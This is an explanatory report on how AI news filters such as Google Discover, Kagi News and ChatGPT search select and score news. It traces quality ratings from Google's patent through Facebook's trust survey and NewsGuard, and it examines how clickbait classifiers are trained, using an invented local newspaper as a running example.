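# Whose standard of quality governs AI systems that filter news

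## What an AI news filter does

A news filter chooses, ranks or withholds news articles for a user. Newspaper editors and press-cutting agencies have long done similar work by hand. This report covers filters that use machine learning, in which software learns a rule from examples, or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Publishers now reach many of their readers through these filters. According to Rijo's *Explaining Google Discover* (2026), Google Discover, a feed of articles shown to people who have not typed a search, has sent more readers to news sites since 2025 than any other part of Google. Chatbots are a smaller but growing channel. In the international survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source.

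Any news filter leaves out most of the articles it collects, because nobody can read thousands a day. Some filters also leave out articles that software has scored as low quality or as clickbait, which draws clicks with a headline that withholds or exaggerates what the article says. These filters need a quality standard, which is the written or learned rule or judgment that determines whether an article or outlet is good enough to show. Usually several parties who never meet each supply part of that standard.

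### One article's route through a filter

The Millbrook Courier, an invented small-town newspaper, accurately reports that the council has voted to close the public swimming pool in March, under the headline "Council decides future of Millbrook pool". The steps below are a composite of how filters work; real filters merge, reorder or skip some of them.

The filter first has to collect the article. Rijo explains that a page becomes eligible for Discover automatically once Google has indexed it for search and it complies with the feed's content policies. Other filters start from a list. Kagi News, an app from the search engine company Kagi, reads only RSS feeds (publishers' machine-readable lists of new articles) that its staff or volunteers have added. If nobody has added the Courier's feed, the app never receives the pool story.

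Software next compares the text of new articles and groups reports of the same event. In Twipe's *Particle* (2025), Sara Beykpour, co-founder of the American news app Particle, says that a story in the app is a cluster of that day's articles on one subject. A national election produces a large cluster, while the Millbrook pool may produce a cluster of one article. A filter that treated the number of reports as a sign of importance would rank the pool very low, however much it matters in Millbrook.

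Many filters then apply a source rating, a score for the outlet as a whole. Under this source-level judgment, everything the Courier prints carries the same mark. Particle's team takes articles from Fox News, Breitbart and MSNBC but excludes conspiracy theories and "extreme fringes", according to News Machines, a media newsletter. Rating outlets takes little work because one decision covers thousands of articles, but it also admits careless articles from well-rated papers and rejects careful ones from badly rated papers. Some systems rate an outlet subject by subject. When Google (2026) updated Discover in February, it gave the example of a local news site that could count as expert on gardening because it runs a gardening section.

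Article-level judgment assesses each piece individually, usually with a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an article or headline belongs to some class, here "clickbait". To build one, a company or research team pays annotators to read thousands of headlines and mark each as clickbait or not. The software adjusts its internal settings to match these training labels as closely as it can, and then scores headlines that nobody has marked. The score predicts the annotators' opinion. Suppose the Courier's headline gets 0.64. If the classifier is well calibrated, the annotators would have labelled about 64 of every 100 headlines with that score "clickbait". A developer can also ask a language model for a score without collecting labels, in which case the judgment comes from the instructions and whatever the model learned in training.

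The filter ranks articles by quality and by relevance, which is its estimate of how likely a particular user is to want the article. For Discover, Google uses saved search history, information from the user's device and, for some items, home location, which it estimates from the IP address if it has no better source. A Millbrook resident might therefore get the pool story when someone forty miles away does not.

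Finally, the filter acts on any article whose score reaches a set threshold. The Courier's headline passes with a threshold of 0.7 but fails with a threshold of 0.6, even though the article is the same. Articles that pass appear in the feed. The filter may demote those that fail, placing them lower in the feed where fewer people see them, or exclude them entirely.

The filter may also rewrite the headline. Google Discover has been putting AI-written headlines on articles since January 2026. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) gives the example of "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Google placed over a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google says these lines are titles for "trending topics". Rewriting the Courier's headline as "Millbrook pool to close in March" would supply the missing fact but also remove much of the reason to open the article.

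### Two kinds of error

To count a filter's mistakes, an evaluator needs a benchmark, a set of human ratings to treat as correct. If raters call 100 of 1,000 articles clickbait, a filter might exclude 110 articles: 80 that the raters called clickbait and 30 that they thought were fine. Those 30 are false positives because the classifier flagged them wrongly, and false exclusions because the filter withheld them. The 20 clickbait articles that the filter let through are false negatives. Unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, raising the threshold lets through more good articles but also more clickbait, and lowering it excludes more of both.

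The 30 sound articles that the filter wrongly excludes are about 3% of the 900 sound articles and about 27% of the 110 exclusions. Both figures are correct, but a company will probably quote the first and an aggrieved publisher the second.

Whether the pool story belongs among the 30 depends on the raters. One panel might accept "Council decides future of Millbrook pool" as an ordinary local headline and count the story's exclusion as an error, while another might object that the headline hides the outcome and count the exclusion as a success. The error count therefore depends on a quality standard, as the filter does.

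### Filters in use in 2026

Google Discover is a platform feed, a stream in which a large technology company selects content from across the whole web for each user. Under its *Discover content policies*, Google bars previews that promise details the article does not contain, and asks news sources for clear dates, bylines and contact information. Google may remove an article that violates these policies, and a site with repeated or egregious violations may lose its eligibility for Discover. Google also uses ranking systems from Google Search. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, reported on 4 December that Google's slides show the feed using search signals aimed at "AI slop", meaning mass-produced machine-written pages, and an eligibility check that filters out low-quality content.

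The Courier's headline shows how these layers can diverge. It doesn't break the rule on misleading previews, because the article delivers the council's decision. But under Google's separate advice to publishers, quoted in Momentic's *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations*, "withholding crucial information required to understand what the content is about" is clickbait. It is unclear whether the outcome of the vote is crucial in that sense. A reader can avoid part of the problem by following the Courier. Google then shows its articles in a "Following" feed, which has a shorter list of prohibitions that doesn't include the rule on misleading previews.

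Newer news apps summarise articles as well as selecting them. According to the company's launch statement, Kagi News reads thousands of feeds a day and uses AI to turn them into one briefing, published around noon UTC. It does not tailor the selection to a person's reading history. Kagi's staff maintain the core categories, such as World and Business, and volunteers assemble the rest in a public repository, Kagi's *Kite* (2024). Its instructions are to choose sources with "high quality content" and to avoid "low quality/gossip/SEO content" (SEO, search engine optimisation, here means pages written to rank well in search). The repository does not define these terms. A category also needs at least 25 feeds before it appears in the app, so Millbrook could hardly have its own, and the Courier would have to compete in a county or regional one.

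Android Authority's *Kagi News is the Google News alternative*, a largely admiring review, criticizes the app for limiting each category to 12 stories and found only seven under Africa, three of them about the football World Cup. The app merges several articles into one AI-written story with links to the sources, so the articles lose their original headlines.

An assistant picks articles only when someone asks. If a Millbrook resident types "what is happening with the pool?", ChatGPT may rewrite the question into one or more search queries, send them to outside search providers, look at the results and search again. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the ranking uses multiple factors meant to help users find "relevant, reliable information", and placement is not guaranteed. The user gets an answer with a few citations instead of a search engine's page of links. The Reuters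 Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news explicitly ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

An outlet can be missing from such answers for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Revealed* (2026), from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, gives the results of a small test with 100 news queries. ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers and the BBC in none. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of the 61 queries that produced a summary. The Guardian has licensed its content to AI companies, while the BBC has tried to block them, and OpenAI told City AM for its article *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that it respects such choices. The BBC was therefore left out at the collection step, for reasons of copyright and money, but a person reading the answer could not tell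 whether that was the reason or whether the BBC had received a low score.

### How exclusion differs from an editor's choice

Newspaper editors were leaving out news before AI filters existed. They print a fraction of what reaches the newsroom and don't publish a list of the rest.

But a newspaper's omissions are the same for every reader. A councillor who thinks the Courier buried the pool story can compare its front page with a rival's and show what is missing. Discover assembles a different feed for each person, so two neighbours in Millbrook would have to compare phones to find out that only one of them had seen the story. An editor's decision also applies to only one publication, and another paper can run a story that the Courier drops. A filter applies its rule to every outlet it collects from, so a change to its threshold affects all of them at once. Discover had more than 800 million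 monthly users in 2018, a figure Google repeated in 2019 and has not updated since.

AI news products differ in how much of their filtering they reveal. Google shows site owners any policy penalties and, if their sites have enough traffic, how often their articles appeared in Discover and how many people clicked. Readers see only what made it into the feed. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices", which is fair for most of these products, though the companies could design them to make those choices visible. When a Kagi News user blocks a keyword, for example, the app shows how many stories the block has hidden in each category. Kagi News is also closer to a newspaper in that its list of sources is public and it does not build each briefing from the user's reading history.

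### The parties whose standard could govern

At least eight parties can put their judgment into a filter, and they do it at different steps.

| Party | Step | What the party contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Before collection; source rating | The article and its headline; professional norms, such as bylines and dates, that others turn into criteria |
| Rating firms | Source rating | Scores for whole outlets |
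| Annotators | Article score; error count | Training labels and benchmark ratings |
| The model's training data | Grouping, article score, rewriting | Learned associations that nobody wrote down as a rule |
| The company | Every step | Policies, choice of sources and labels, the threshold, the action taken |
| The public | Collection; source rating | Volunteer source lists, or surveys of which outlets people trust |
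| The state | Collection; display | Copyright law, and duties to remove, label or disclose |
| The reader | Relevance; display | Follows, blocks, written instructions, and clicks |

In some products, one of these parties has the most prominent role. *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, which has scored news sites for nearly a decade, launched a chat assistant in June 2026 based on its own database of 12,000 publishers. *news-tldr.com* (Meenan, 2026) describes a filter that Meenan built for personal use, out of irritation with duplicates, sponsored posts and "low-information clickbait". Its feeds were chosen to include both left-wing and right-wing sources. In the large commercial filters, the company holds the most places in the table because it decides how much weight to give ratings and labels, even when it borrows them.

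The parties will often agree. Almost anyone would reject a page of invented celebrity deaths, for example. But they could disagree about the pool story. A rating firm could approve the Courier while annotators mark its headline as clickbait. The company could set the threshold at 0.6 to keep complaints down, though the resident who swims there on Tuesdays would have wanted to know. Anyone who builds, regulates or relies on a news filter has to settle which of them should prevail at which step, and who should be able to check the result.

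## How news quality came to be scored

People wrote down what good journalism should do long before anyone tried to score it. In 1947 the Commission on Freedom of the Press, usually called the Hutchins Commission after its chairman, Robert Hutchins, published *A Free and Responsible Press*. The commission wanted truthful reporting that puts events in context, a forum for criticism, and a representative picture of the groups in society. It made these demands of the American press as a whole, and a single newspaper could hardly meet them all.

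Press councils applied standards case by case. Britain's, which began work in 1953, heard complaints about particular articles and decided whether the newspaper had behaved properly, but it kept no running score. Scoring came from academics and the newspaper industry's own researchers. In 1977 Leo Bogart, an industry researcher, asked several hundred American editors to rank measurable signs of a good newspaper, and they put a high ratio of staff-written copy to wire-agency copy first. Stephen Lacy and Frederick Fico later combined measures of this kind into an index and used it to compare newspaper groups. Most of an index like theirs can be computed by measuring the copy in back issues, and none of it requires anyone to judge whether the reporting is right.

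### Google's thirteen metrics

In September 2003, a year after launching Google News, Google applied for a patent on ranking articles by the quality of their source. In *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (Google Patents), it explained that a search for a subject such as "Iraq" could return thousands of articles that were all relevant but came from sources of uneven quality. Google proposed giving each outlet a "source rank" based on some or all of thirteen metrics.

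| Metric | How Google proposed to measure it |
|---|---|
| Output | Non-duplicate articles per week or month |
| Article length | Average number of words or sentences |
| Importance of coverage | How many other articles exist on the subjects the outlet covers |
| Breaking news | How soon the outlet publishes after the first report of an event |
| Usage | Clicks from the news search page, adjusted for how often users saw the link |
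| Human opinion | Polls, prizes, the outlet's age, or scores from evaluators |
| Circulation | Print sales or published web traffic figures |
| Staff size | Number of different journalists' names in its articles |
| Bureaus | Number of news bureaus |
| Original reporting | People, places and organisations that earlier articles on the story don't mention |
| Breadth | Number of topics or sections |
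| International diversity | Number of countries its visitors or incoming links come from |
| Writing style | Automated tests of spelling, grammar and reading level |

A server could multiply each metric by a weight and add the results, or it could first divide each metric by the highest value any outlet achieved. In Google's example, an outlet with 2 points for international popularity gets 0.2 because the highest score is 10.

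At least five of the metrics (output, circulation, staff, bureaus and breadth) tend to rise with the size of the organisation. None of the metrics on the list compares a report with what happened, though the evaluators under "human opinion" might. The Millbrook Courier, our invented paper, would score badly on most of them. In one version of the breaking-news metric, an outlet earns credit only if more than 30 articles cover the same event. The Courier was first to report the swimming pool's closure, but it would get no credit because nobody else reported it.

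Google was open about which outlets it expected to score highest. It called CNN and the BBC "widely regarded as high quality sources", and wrote that hometown news sources "may be of lower quality". It offered no evidence for either statement. To explain the usage metric, it contrasted CNN with an imaginary "Unknown Town News, which users may avoid".

To rank the search results, Google would combine the source rank with the score that the article already had:

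new score = α × old score + β × source rank

Here α and β are constants that the company chooses. Suppose a local story has an old score of 0.9, reflecting its relevance to the search, and its outlet has a source rank of 0.2. A national story has an old score of 0.7 and a source rank of 0.9. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the local story gets 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 and the national one gets 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78, so the national story ranks first. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the local story ranks first, 0.83 to 0.72.

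With Google's sample weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the local story narrowly wins, 0.76 to 0.74. If the two weights add up to 1, the national story moves ahead once β passes 2/9, or about 0.22. An engineer who raised β from 0.20 to 0.25 would therefore put the national story first, even though nobody's opinion of either article or outlet had changed.

A patent covers what a company might build, so this one doesn't establish which metrics Google News used or how much weight each had. But it is an unusually complete record of how engineers at the time proposed to measure news quality with numbers that a server could add up.

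### Facebook asks its users

In January 2018 Facebook turned to its users to judge which news outlets to trust. In a post quoted by The Next Web, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook was not comfortable making that decision itself and that outside experts "would likely not solve the objectivity problem". Publishers had reason to worry about any change in Facebook's ranking, since they were getting 24% of their online traffic from the site on average, according to figures in Fox Business' *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*.

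Facebook's two-question survey, which Nieman Lab (2018) reprinted, asked people whether they recognised a website and then how much they trusted it, on a five-point scale from "entirely" to "not at all". Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, said that "broadly trusted" meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, so an outlet with a devoted following would gain nothing if everyone else distrusted it.

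Mosseri (2018) announced that outlets with high scores might gain distribution and those with low scores might lose it. Facebook extended the scheme that summer to India, Brazil and five European countries. It told Engadget (2018) that it did not plan to release individual publishers' scores because they gave an incomplete picture of how the feed ranked stories. Publishers therefore had no score to dispute. Mosseri said that outlets too obscure to register in the survey would not be penalised, although better-known ones could still outrank them. The Reuters Institute's *Which Brands do we Trust and Why?* raised the related concern that trust scores might favour long-established brands over tabloids and digital-born outlets, which also often produce high-quality journalism.

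Users supplied the ratings, but Facebook wrote the questions, defined "broadly" and decided how much the answers counted. Mosseri was therefore only half right to insist that Facebook was "not actually deciding what is trusted and what is not". *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* (Tobitt, 2021) reports that in 2021 the company was still demoting publishers that its users found "broadly untrusted". The company could also drop this signal, and the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* records that it did so in March 2023.

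Facebook's other quality signals were also short-lived. Engadget reported that after the 2020 US election Facebook gave more weight to an internal score for "news ecosystem quality", which favoured outlets such as CNN and NPR over partisan sites such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, but reversed the change within weeks. Brown and Levin (2020) announced in *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* that the feed would favour original reporting and articles with clear authorship. Facebook dropped the authorship signal in December 2021 because it "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem". In July 2025 Meta also removed its guideline on unoriginal news articles.

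### Can the public tell good sources from bad?

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the idea behind Facebook's survey in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two online surveys, 1,010 and 970 Americans rated how familiar they were with 60 outlets and how much they trusted each one. Twenty of the outlets were mainstream, 22 were "hyperpartisan" sites that cover real events with a heavy slant, and 18 published invented stories.

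According to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, Democrats in one survey gave mainstream outlets an average of 2.9 out of 5, and Republicans gave them 2.3. Republicans rated Fox News higher than Democrats did, at 3.2 compared with 2.4. But both parties gave the hyperpartisan sites 1.8, and the fake news sites got 1.9 from Democrats and 1.7 from Republicans.

Pennycook and Rand also asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the same outlets. When they gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, the public's ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. As Nieman Lab noted, most of that agreement came from the very low marks both groups gave to the hyperpartisan and fake sites. The two groups disagreed much more about the mainstream outlets.

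The results counted against Facebook's decision to use trust ratings only from people who recognised the outlet. When Pennycook and Rand did the same, the crowd became much worse at separating good sources from bad. Rand said this was because most people who know fake news sites like them. Facebook's requirement of varied reading habits may have offset some of this, but nobody outside the company could check without the scores.

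Counting everyone's rating creates a different problem because, when people have never heard of an outlet, "the default is to not trust," as Rand told Nieman Lab. That default helps keep out an invented news site, but it would also give a low score to the Millbrook Courier, which hardly anyone outside Millbrook knows. Pennycook and Rand suggested showing people sample articles before asking for a rating. This seems better than either rule, though it would take respondents longer than Facebook's two questions.

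### NewsGuard's points

Rating organisations use trained staff, whereas Facebook used the public. NewsGuard lists AI providers and news aggregators among its customers and reports covering more than 35,000 sources, including podcasts and television networks (*News Reliability Ratings*). Its journalists score each website as a whole on nine pass-or-fail criteria, which the company last updated in April 2026 (*Website Rating Process and Criteria*).

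| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
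| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard rates a site with 60 points or more as at least "credible with exceptions" and one with fewer as "unreliable". Until it changed its display, it showed the first group in green and the second in red. In its *Note to Users*, the company explained that two colours oversimplified its work and that it was "not in the business of telling anyone not to read anything". Advertisers can still use 60 points as a cutoff.

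NewsGuard's criteria don't put a small newsroom at a disadvantage the way Google's metrics would. Spotlight PA analyzed NewsGuard data on 160 local news sites in Pennsylvania and found that 70% were highly credible. This is some evidence against Google's remark about hometown sources, although Google's idea of quality included writing and accuracy, and NewsGuard's criteria also reward disclosure.

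The weights produce some odd results near the cutoff between ratings. Suppose the Courier has never printed a falsehood, but it went a year without publishing a correction, runs the editor's opinions among the news, and doesn't disclose its owner, its editor or which articles are advertisements. It loses 45 points, about half of them for what it fails to disclose, and its score of 55 makes it "unreliable". A site that fails the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, but passes everything else loses 40 points, and its score of 60 makes it "credible with exceptions". This case is unlikely, because a site that keeps publishing falsehoods will probably fail on corrections too and drop to 47.5.

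NewsGuard admits to some of this roughness. It says that partial credit isn't feasible when people rate thousands of sites, and that professional outlets in dangerous places lose five points for withholding reporters' names to protect them. Before publishing a rating, an analyst contacts any outlet that seems likely to fail a criterion and includes its comments in the assessment. Senior editors and both chief executives review every assessment. NewsGuard also publishes complaints from outlets. It says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

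Critics on the right accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservatives, and the left-wing site Consortium News sued it for defamation and lost. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), the company's response to a Federal Trade Commission investigation, points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. These pairs show that NewsGuard doesn't simply mark down right-wing outlets, but a few examples chosen by the company can't settle whether its ratings are fair on average.

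The researcher Jula Lühring gives a different explanation for the low scores of many right-leaning American sites. In a statement from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Lühring said that small partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices and transparency measures, so they get an "objectively lower" score under NewsGuard's criteria. This answers the charge that NewsGuard applies its criteria unevenly, but it doesn't address the objection that the criteria themselves are wrong.

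### Other ways to rate an outlet

Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website founded by Dave Van Zandt, also rates whole outlets. Its researchers and journalists assess how factual an outlet's reporting is and which way it leans politically. Higher scores on the ten-point factual scale mean less factual reporting, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* treats a score of 7 or more as "low" or "very low". The site takes correction requests, but unlike NewsGuard, it doesn't ask every outlet for comment as part of the rating.

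Ad Fontes Media rates an outlet by scoring a sample of its articles. At least three analysts, balanced between people who describe themselves as left, right and centre, score each article for reliability and bias. This balance guards against one political side dominating the result, but not against a belief that all the analysts share. The outlet has no chance to respond before they score its work.

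The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders launched in 2018, asks outlets to assess themselves. An outlet answers a long questionnaire, based on a European standard from 2019, about its ownership, editorial rules and handling of complaints. It publishes the answers and can then pay an independent auditor to certify them. The audit covers the outlet's procedures, so a certified outlet can still publish a bad article. Certification also takes paperwork, so a good outlet that can't spare the time for it has no certificate.

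### How closely the ratings agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The sets came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes, the eight fact-checkers in Pennycook and Rand's study, Lasser and colleagues' compilation of existing lists of problematic sites, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources. They put every set on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each pair on the outlets that both had rated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which the paper describes as substantial agreement on the relative quality of outlets.

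Agreement on order can coexist with quite different scores, as some of the paper's examples illustrate.

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
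| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Suppose a filter drops every outlet that scores below 0.60. It would keep Fox News and Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, under the Ad Fontes scores but drop both, along with the Chicago Tribune, under the fact-checkers' scores. Overall, 80% of the outlets the fact-checkers rated fall below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Much of that gap comes from the choice of outlets, since two-thirds of those on the fact-checkers' list were hyperpartisan or fake news sites. Still, a company that applies NewsGuard's cutoff of 60 to someone else's ratings will filter out a different set of outlets than it would with NewsGuard's own.

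The correlations are lower partly because of how Lin and colleagues coded the data. The Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, so they gave each listed site a 0 and every other site a 1. What Does It Mean, which the fact-checkers scored 0.00, was not listed and so received a 1.

### From agreement to validity

Lin and colleagues infer from the agreement between the sets of ratings that the differences between outlets "may be veridical", but they concede that a bias shared by all the sets would remain in the combined ratings. Raters could agree because they each detected the same real quality, or because they learned the same idea of quality in the same profession.

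There is good reason to suspect that news raters agree partly because they share principles and data. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compared two rating organisations and described both sets of criteria as inspired by principles of good journalism. Some of the six sets of ratings in Lin and colleagues' study also share data. The Iffy index takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so we can learn very little from agreement between those two.

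Facebook's experience seems to suggest the opposite. Mosseri said that when the company consulted experts before its survey, it found "a massive amount of disagreement" among media organisations about what makes a publication credible. Both findings can be true, because editors may disagree about criteria such as the use of anonymous sources and still agree that Reuters is better than Infowars.

Easy comparisons like that one can also produce a high correlation by themselves. For example, two raters might score 20 good outlets and 40 bad ones, each giving the good ones 0.8 on average and the bad ones 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. Even if their scores are unrelated within each group, the overall correlation is about 0.92. A figure like Pennycook and Rand's 0.90 is therefore compatible with very little agreement about which mainstream outlet is better than another.

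The agreement is still good evidence for excluding the worst outlets. Republicans, Democrats and fact-checkers don't share a professional training, yet all of them distrusted the sites that invent stories, and the simplest explanation is that those sites do invent stories. The agreement is much weaker evidence for ranking the Chicago Tribune against Fox News, or either of them against the Courier. Researchers could get stronger evidence from outside the ratings by drawing articles at random from highly and poorly rated outlets, hiding the outlets' names, and having people check the facts. That would test accuracy, but not whether an outlet covers what its readers need to know.

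Researchers more often use the existing ratings as a benchmark for something else. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) proposed treating a politically diverse audience as a sign of quality, and tested the idea against experts' source ratings. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* uses existing outlet ratings to define low-quality news on seven social media platforms. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* extends Lin and colleagues' approach to 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries, including the websites of 892 leading universities. Because these universities appear in a ranking of academic excellence, Science Feedback gave each website the maximum score for that source.

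No organisation has rated every outlet, so combining ratings also means filling gaps. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict each missing score from the existing ones. They generated several versions of the completed data and kept the one in which the rating sets agreed most. In simulations, the method recovered missing scores fairly well. But the eight fact-checkers had rated only 60 outlets, so nearly all the "fact-checker" scores in the completed data are predictions for outlets they never rated.

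## How clickbait classifiers are taught what clickbait is

Source ratings can't separate the Courier's plain headlines from its teasing ones, so filters that try to do so usually rely on a classifier. The classifier learns from examples labelled by annotators, so its results will reflect any disagreement among them about what clickbait is, or any definition they used that most readers would reject.

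### Four definitions and some hard headlines

Researchers have defined clickbait by what a headline withholds, how far it exaggerates, whether the article delivers what the headline promises, and how emotional the wording is. Most definitions combine more than one of these criteria. Potthast and Hagen (2018), in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, count as clickbait both exaggerations such as "will blow your mind" and needless omissions such as "This actor fell ...". *BanClickThumb* (2026), a dataset of Bengali YouTube videos, covers titles and thumbnails that are "exaggerated, misleading, or unfulfilled by the video".

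In *Te Ahorré Un Click*, Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) define clickbait solely as deliberately omitting information to make readers curious enough to click. Annotators couldn't label an editor's intentions, so they judged whether the headline left out something that the outlet's usual readers couldn't infer from the context.

The four definitions give different verdicts on quite ordinary headlines.

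| Headline (translated where necessary) | Withholds information | Exaggerates | Article fails to deliver | Emotional style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Africa eradicates polio: How it achieved this historic milestone" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Crocodile ate two sharks on an australian beach" | No | No | No | Arguable |
| "Sensation: Niko Kovač new Bayern coach" | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| "Argentina's unofficial dollar: find out here its price today" | Yes | No | No | No |
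| "Will vaccination against coronavirus be mandatory?" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Council decides future of Millbrook pool" | Yes | No | No | No |

The headlines about polio, sharks, the dollar and vaccination, and the judgments about whether they withhold information, come from Mordecki and colleagues. The polio article answered its question at length and, in their view, with good journalism, but the vaccination article never answered its question. A definition based on withholding information puts both in the same class, although only the vaccination article would make a reader who clicked feel cheated.

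The dollar story is a service article, which people open to look something up. It gave the promised price, 145 pesos, but the newspaper could have put that number in the headline so readers didn't have to click. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the standard is meant to save readers time or protect them from deception.

The shark headline is shocking but true and complete, so it counts as clickbait only under a definition based on style. The same goes for the football headline, which has the shouting tone of a tabloid scoop but gives the whole story in six words. Celebrity gossip causes similar trouble. In trials described in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter* (2018), paid annotators marked gossip as clickbait so often that Potthast, Gollub and colleagues added a warning not to confuse clickbait with irrelevance.

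Context can reverse a label even under a single definition. In June 2020 a headline reported that an unnamed golfer had tested positive for coronavirus during a PGA Tour tournament. Mordecki and colleagues did not count it as clickbait, because the first case on the tour was news whoever the player was. They did count a similar headline from that November about an unnamed Real Madrid player. By then matches went ahead regardless, and readers mainly wanted to know who would miss the game. A classifier given only a headline's words cannot learn this difference.

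### Learning the outlet instead of the trick

The quickest way to collect thousands of labelled headlines is to label them by source. Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues (2016), in *Stop Clickbait*, took their non-clickbait headlines from Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site with a strict style guide, and relied on the site's own checks to keep clickbait out. For clickbait, they collected 8,069 articles from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and three similar sites. Six volunteers reviewed this second group, with at least three reading each headline, and marked 7,623 as clickbait. Many of the exceptions came from BuzzFeed's news section. The team kept 7,500 headlines of each class.

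Every clickbait headline in the finished dataset therefore came from one set of sites, and every other headline came from Wikinews. The two groups differed in much more than their use of clickbait tricks. About 22% of the clickbait headlines contained a contraction such as "you'll", compared with 0.6% of those from Wikinews. Typical subjects on Wikinews were "earthquake", "court" and "police", while the other sites' included "dog", "photos" and "you".

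The team's best classifier labelled 93% of headlines correctly, but a model could classify many of them correctly just by learning that Wikinews covers earthquakes and doesn't use contractions. Such a model would accept a serious headline that omits the main fact and flag a conversational one that states it.

Potthast and colleagues point out that sorting by outlet can also make annotators look more consistent than they are. The volunteers in the 2016 study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, on a scale where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. But the researchers had not hidden the sources or shuffled the two groups together, so a volunteer who knew that a headline came from ViralNova could label it without considering its wording.

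In April 2016, Chakraborty and colleagues tested their classifier on other sites by having 37 people use it as a browser extension. It correctly classified 94% of the links they encountered. On the New York Times, however, users said about one in six of the headlines it flagged were not clickbait. The test relied on users to report mistakes, so it probably missed some. It is still decent evidence that the classifier had learned something about clickbait beyond how to tell BuzzFeed from Wikinews.

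Researchers still use data of this kind. Apache SystemDS's *Datasets for SystemDS* describes a popular collection that takes its clickbait from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and similar sites, and its other headlines from Wikinews, the New York Times, the Guardian and The Hindu. *ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) reached 96.93% accuracy on 32,000 headlines sorted in much the same way. A simpler version of the model, using only counts of characters, punctuation marks and types of word, still reached 88%. This suggests that classifying the headlines in this dataset is mostly a matter of recognising a house style. Mordecki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the nearly perfect scores in several older papers.

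### Five annotators and a four-point scale

Potthast and colleagues built the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017 to avoid this confusion. They collected 38,517 tweets from the 27 most retweeted English-language news publishers, taking at most ten per publisher per day over five months, and made no assumption about which publishers were respectable. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each tweet for a cent. They judged it as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting, which the corpus records as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

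The instructions quoted definitions from Facebook, Wikipedia and a Twitter account that gives away clickbait answers, but left each worker to decide exactly what counted as clickbait. Every batch of ten tweets included two on which earlier workers had all agreed. The team looked closely at anyone who often disagreed with those earlier ratings, and it rejected 35.9% of all ratings over the whole project. A check like this is unavoidable at a cent a tweet, but it may also have removed careful workers who had an unusual idea of clickbait.

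Even after this screening, the workers often disagreed. Kappa was 0.21 on the four-point scale and 0.36 when the team merged the four grades into two. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators call a quarter of tweets clickbait, two of them will agree by chance 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). A kappa of 0.36 then means that they agree about 76% of the time. Trained experts did no better on the team's previous corpus, with a kappa of 0.35, so low pay and inexperience can't fully explain the disagreement.

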